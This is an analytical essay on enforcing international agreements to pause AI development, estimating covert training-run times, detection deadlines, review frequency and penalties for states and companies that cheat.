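A forbidden run may not take long. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that inspectors can't fully rule out hidden sites with computing power equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips, though the larger size would be hard to conceal. The table gives estimated times for a run at such sites, and in a declared data centre that secretly diverts 3% of its 100,000 chips. These estimates assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

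| Chips used for the forbidden run | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (3% of a declared data centre) | 10 days | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 (hidden site) | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 (hidden site) | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the smaller hidden site could match its training in 12 days. If a verifier reanalysed the data a year later, most of the runs in the table would have finished, and the violator might already have used the model to speed up its own AI research or break into other countries' computers.

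In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the time the leader takes to detect the violation, plus the time it takes to restart its own programme, must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

In Gan's example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. It shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a later breakout begins with more computing power. Detection within a year would be adequate at first. But if the follower broke out in month 12 and the leader found out ten months later, the follower would already be ahead. The exact dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan's game also leaves out any punishment after a successful breakout, so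 a finding that comes too late has no value in the model.

A powerful violator may escape punishment even if the finding comes in time. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. A great power that cheats doesn't need such backing, and all four conditions for deterrence could fail at once: nobody can punish it, it keeps the model, the leaders responsible may leave office before anyone looks, and it controls the records.

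### Rates from a world that is racing

Leads in AI have been short. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Gan uses a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months, both taken from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Catching up takes longer than the lead because the follower has been copying the leader's discoveries, and has less and less to copy once the leader stops. In Gan's model, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but this figure follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it.

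If rivals kept racing at these rates, a secretly trained model would be unremarkable within about a year, and little advantage would be left to take away if the finding came two years later. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls, by a factor of three each year in the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. Over ten years that is a factor of about 59,000, so a run that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take fewer than 10²¹.

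However, these rates describe a world without an agreement. A working agreement would slow the rivals, and might also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a recommended agreement called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A cheat could stay ahead for years under such an agreement, because the complying countries would not be trying to catch up.

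An agreement that holds rivals still raises the gain from cheating, but it also leaves more time for detection to matter. Suppose a lead is worth the same for every month it lasts. In a race where rivals catch up in six months, the cheater gets six months of lead, and a review one year after the run comes too late to reduce it. Under an agreement that holds rivals still for five years, the cheater could get 60 months. If a yearly review has a 30% chance of finding the violation, and discovery ends the lead, the cheater can expect to keep it for about 33 months. Detection therefore removes about 45% of the gain even without a penalty. But 33 months is still more than five times the gain available in the race, so the agreement needs larger penalties as well as later reviews.

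### What discovery can still stop

One forbidden model may not secure a lasting advantage. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks a 36-month pause at the start overtakes the leader, whose programme is frozen. But the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, if it restarts on schedule. Once the follower is ahead, it can no longer copy, and its own research is much slower. Cheating benefits the follower in this case only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before either side reaches that level.

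A secret programme would probably also be short of chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate of about 0.5% for the share of the world's AI computing that a competent Chinese covert project could divert. The underlying analysis, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for a diversion that begins a year before the deal and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence.

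Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed. On that assumption, a project with 0.5% of the world's computing power would need about seven years to make the progress that a programme with 25% could make in one. The time falls from roughly 16 years for a project with 0.1% to four years for one with 1.4%. If the secret project needs seven years, a discovery in year three could stop most of the work, provided inspectors can find the chips or cut off what the project needs. Better algorithms leaking from permitted research would shorten these times. *Five counterintuitive insights* still puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at around 20%, so slow progress is only a partial safeguard.

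A violator also needs chips to run the model for many users, or to run thousands of copies that do research. If most of the world's chips are in monitored data centres, the parties can ban the model there, even though they can't delete every copy. They can also stop deliveries of new chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, speculates that about three factories make all the processor dies for AI chips. The governments that control those factories would then have strong leverage over everyone else, though not much over each other.

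Companies are easier to punish than states. A government that takes part in the agreement in good faith can fine a company or withdraw its licence, even years later, if the company still exists. For punishing managers and engineers, Scher points to the visa bans and asset freezes that the UN Security Council has imposed over North Korea's weapons programme, though he acknowledges that some countries violate the sanctions. He estimates that the leading AI companies employ only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff. A secret project would therefore have to recruit from a small group. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its training over many small clusters.

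Punishing a state depends more on its future dealings with other countries. Even a great power wants trade and further agreements, and Daley suggests suspending reciprocal access to markets as a penalty. He also thinks agreements to monitor AI are most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last. If he is right, many of the states willing to sign would expect to need other countries' cooperation afterwards, so a late penalty could still hurt them. The exception would be a state that signed only to gain time for a decisive breakout.

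The agreement may not last long enough to impose the penalty. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly over time and penalties lapse when the slowdown breaks down or degrades, the violator in the simple model of deterrence weights the penalty at about 27% instead of 32%, so the smallest penalty that deters rises from 3.1 to 3.7 times the gain.

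Allowing for later penalties changes Gan's result too. In the example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Exposure in time turns a breakout into a race, so a country complies if the chance of timely exposure is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Suppose that a successful breakout also brings an expected later loss of L. The required chance becomes

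(0.7 − L) / (2.2 − L).

If L is 0.35, the required chance of timely exposure falls to 19%. If L is 0.7, the country complies even if that chance is zero. But with the ten-year archive in the simple model, a violator who has escaped the first analysis gives a later penalty only about a quarter of its full weight. The penalty would therefore have to be about 1.4 to make L 0.35, and about 2.9 to make it 0.7. The larger penalty is nearly as much as a successful breakout is worth. An archive could plausibly reduce how much prompt detection an agreement needs, but it could hardly replace it. This argument uses assumed values, since no AI agreement has existed long enough to supply real ones.

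### How often to look again

Daley treats both the acceptable time to detection and the size of the run that inspectors must be able to find as partly political decisions. Gan's example at least shows the trade-off between how often reviews happen and how good they are. The table gives the share of current violations that each review must find to deter a breakout, assuming that reviews come at random times, each has an independent chance of success and the response is immediate.

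| Time since the pause began | Catch-up time | Share a monthly review must find | Share a yearly review must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 3% | 38% |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 4% | 53% |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 7% | 80% |

A review once a decade couldn't meet the first requirement even if it found every violation. Random timing matters for the yearly review because a violator who knows the date can start the day after it and, once the catch-up time is under a year, finish before the next review.

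Frequent reviews look much easier, but they are less likely to be independent of one another, because detection methods improve little in a month. To be independent, a monthly review has to examine records the verifier hasn't checked before or use new tips. Reviews years apart can benefit from better methods, but by then a breakout may have succeeded.

Detection **within weeks** suits large runs in declared data centres, especially those that take a month or more. The violator might lose the computing time and gain nothing from it. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what happens within days of an alarm, because negotiating the response could take longer than the rest of the run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. They also expect inspection procedures to need continual revision,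 because AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months.

The first response to a finding should be easy to reverse, such as getting access to more records or briefly halting the suspect chips. False alarms add up quickly over monthly reviews, so automatic sanctions would punish too many innocent parties.

A **yearly review** could deter violations that take a long time, such as slowly diverting a small share of a declared data centre's chips. In the first table, the largest run on diverted chips takes 2.6 years, so at least two yearly reviews would happen during it. The verifier could add up a year's unexplained computing time and use tips that weren't available when the records were new. This schedule might also deter a company that needs several years of sales to profit from a forbidden model.

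The agreed response would be to withdraw what the violator still needs: its licence, new chips and permission to run the model. If the violator is a state, the other parties could also resume their own development, as in Gan's game, but only after preparing for it. A one-month delay in restarting moves the last date at which Gan's agreement holds from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Restarting also gives up some of the safety the agreement was meant to provide. As Iklé pointed out, ending the violator's lead doesn't by itself make cheating unprofitable.

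Plan A contains a more drastic arrangement, in which the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where their owners couldn't defend them. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its chips before the other could seize them. A state that ended the deal by cheating would therefore lose much of its computing power, but so would the other state.

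Agreements can also make yearly reviews more useful by lengthening the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to turn a decision to cheat into a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if the parties scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI models, and they accept that this could make a breakout much faster.

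A review ten years after a violation offers almost no protection against a state that expects a decisive advantage within months. It could deter a company that expects to still exist by then, and individuals who expect to still have careers. It might also deter a state from small violations that bring limited advantages.

Reanalysis may be most useful for checking false declarations made when the agreement began. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number unaccounted for on the order of a million, out of 20.2 million produced. A state that hid chips would have to keep its story consistent with sales records, satellite images and the memories of its staff for as long as the agreement lasted. The chips would be outdated after ten years, but evidence of them could lead inspectors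 to a programme that was still running.

To deter anyone, the agreement would have to allow punishment for at least as long as it kept the records, and hold a company's successors responsible for its violations. It could require a state that had cheated to give up some of its permitted computing power for several years, even under a new government. It could also offer lower penalties to people who confessed before a review.

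Military action would make little sense against a training run that ended ten years ago. The draft agreement that MIRI summarises recognises a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, if other methods fail. That threat depends on finding the facility before the work is finished.
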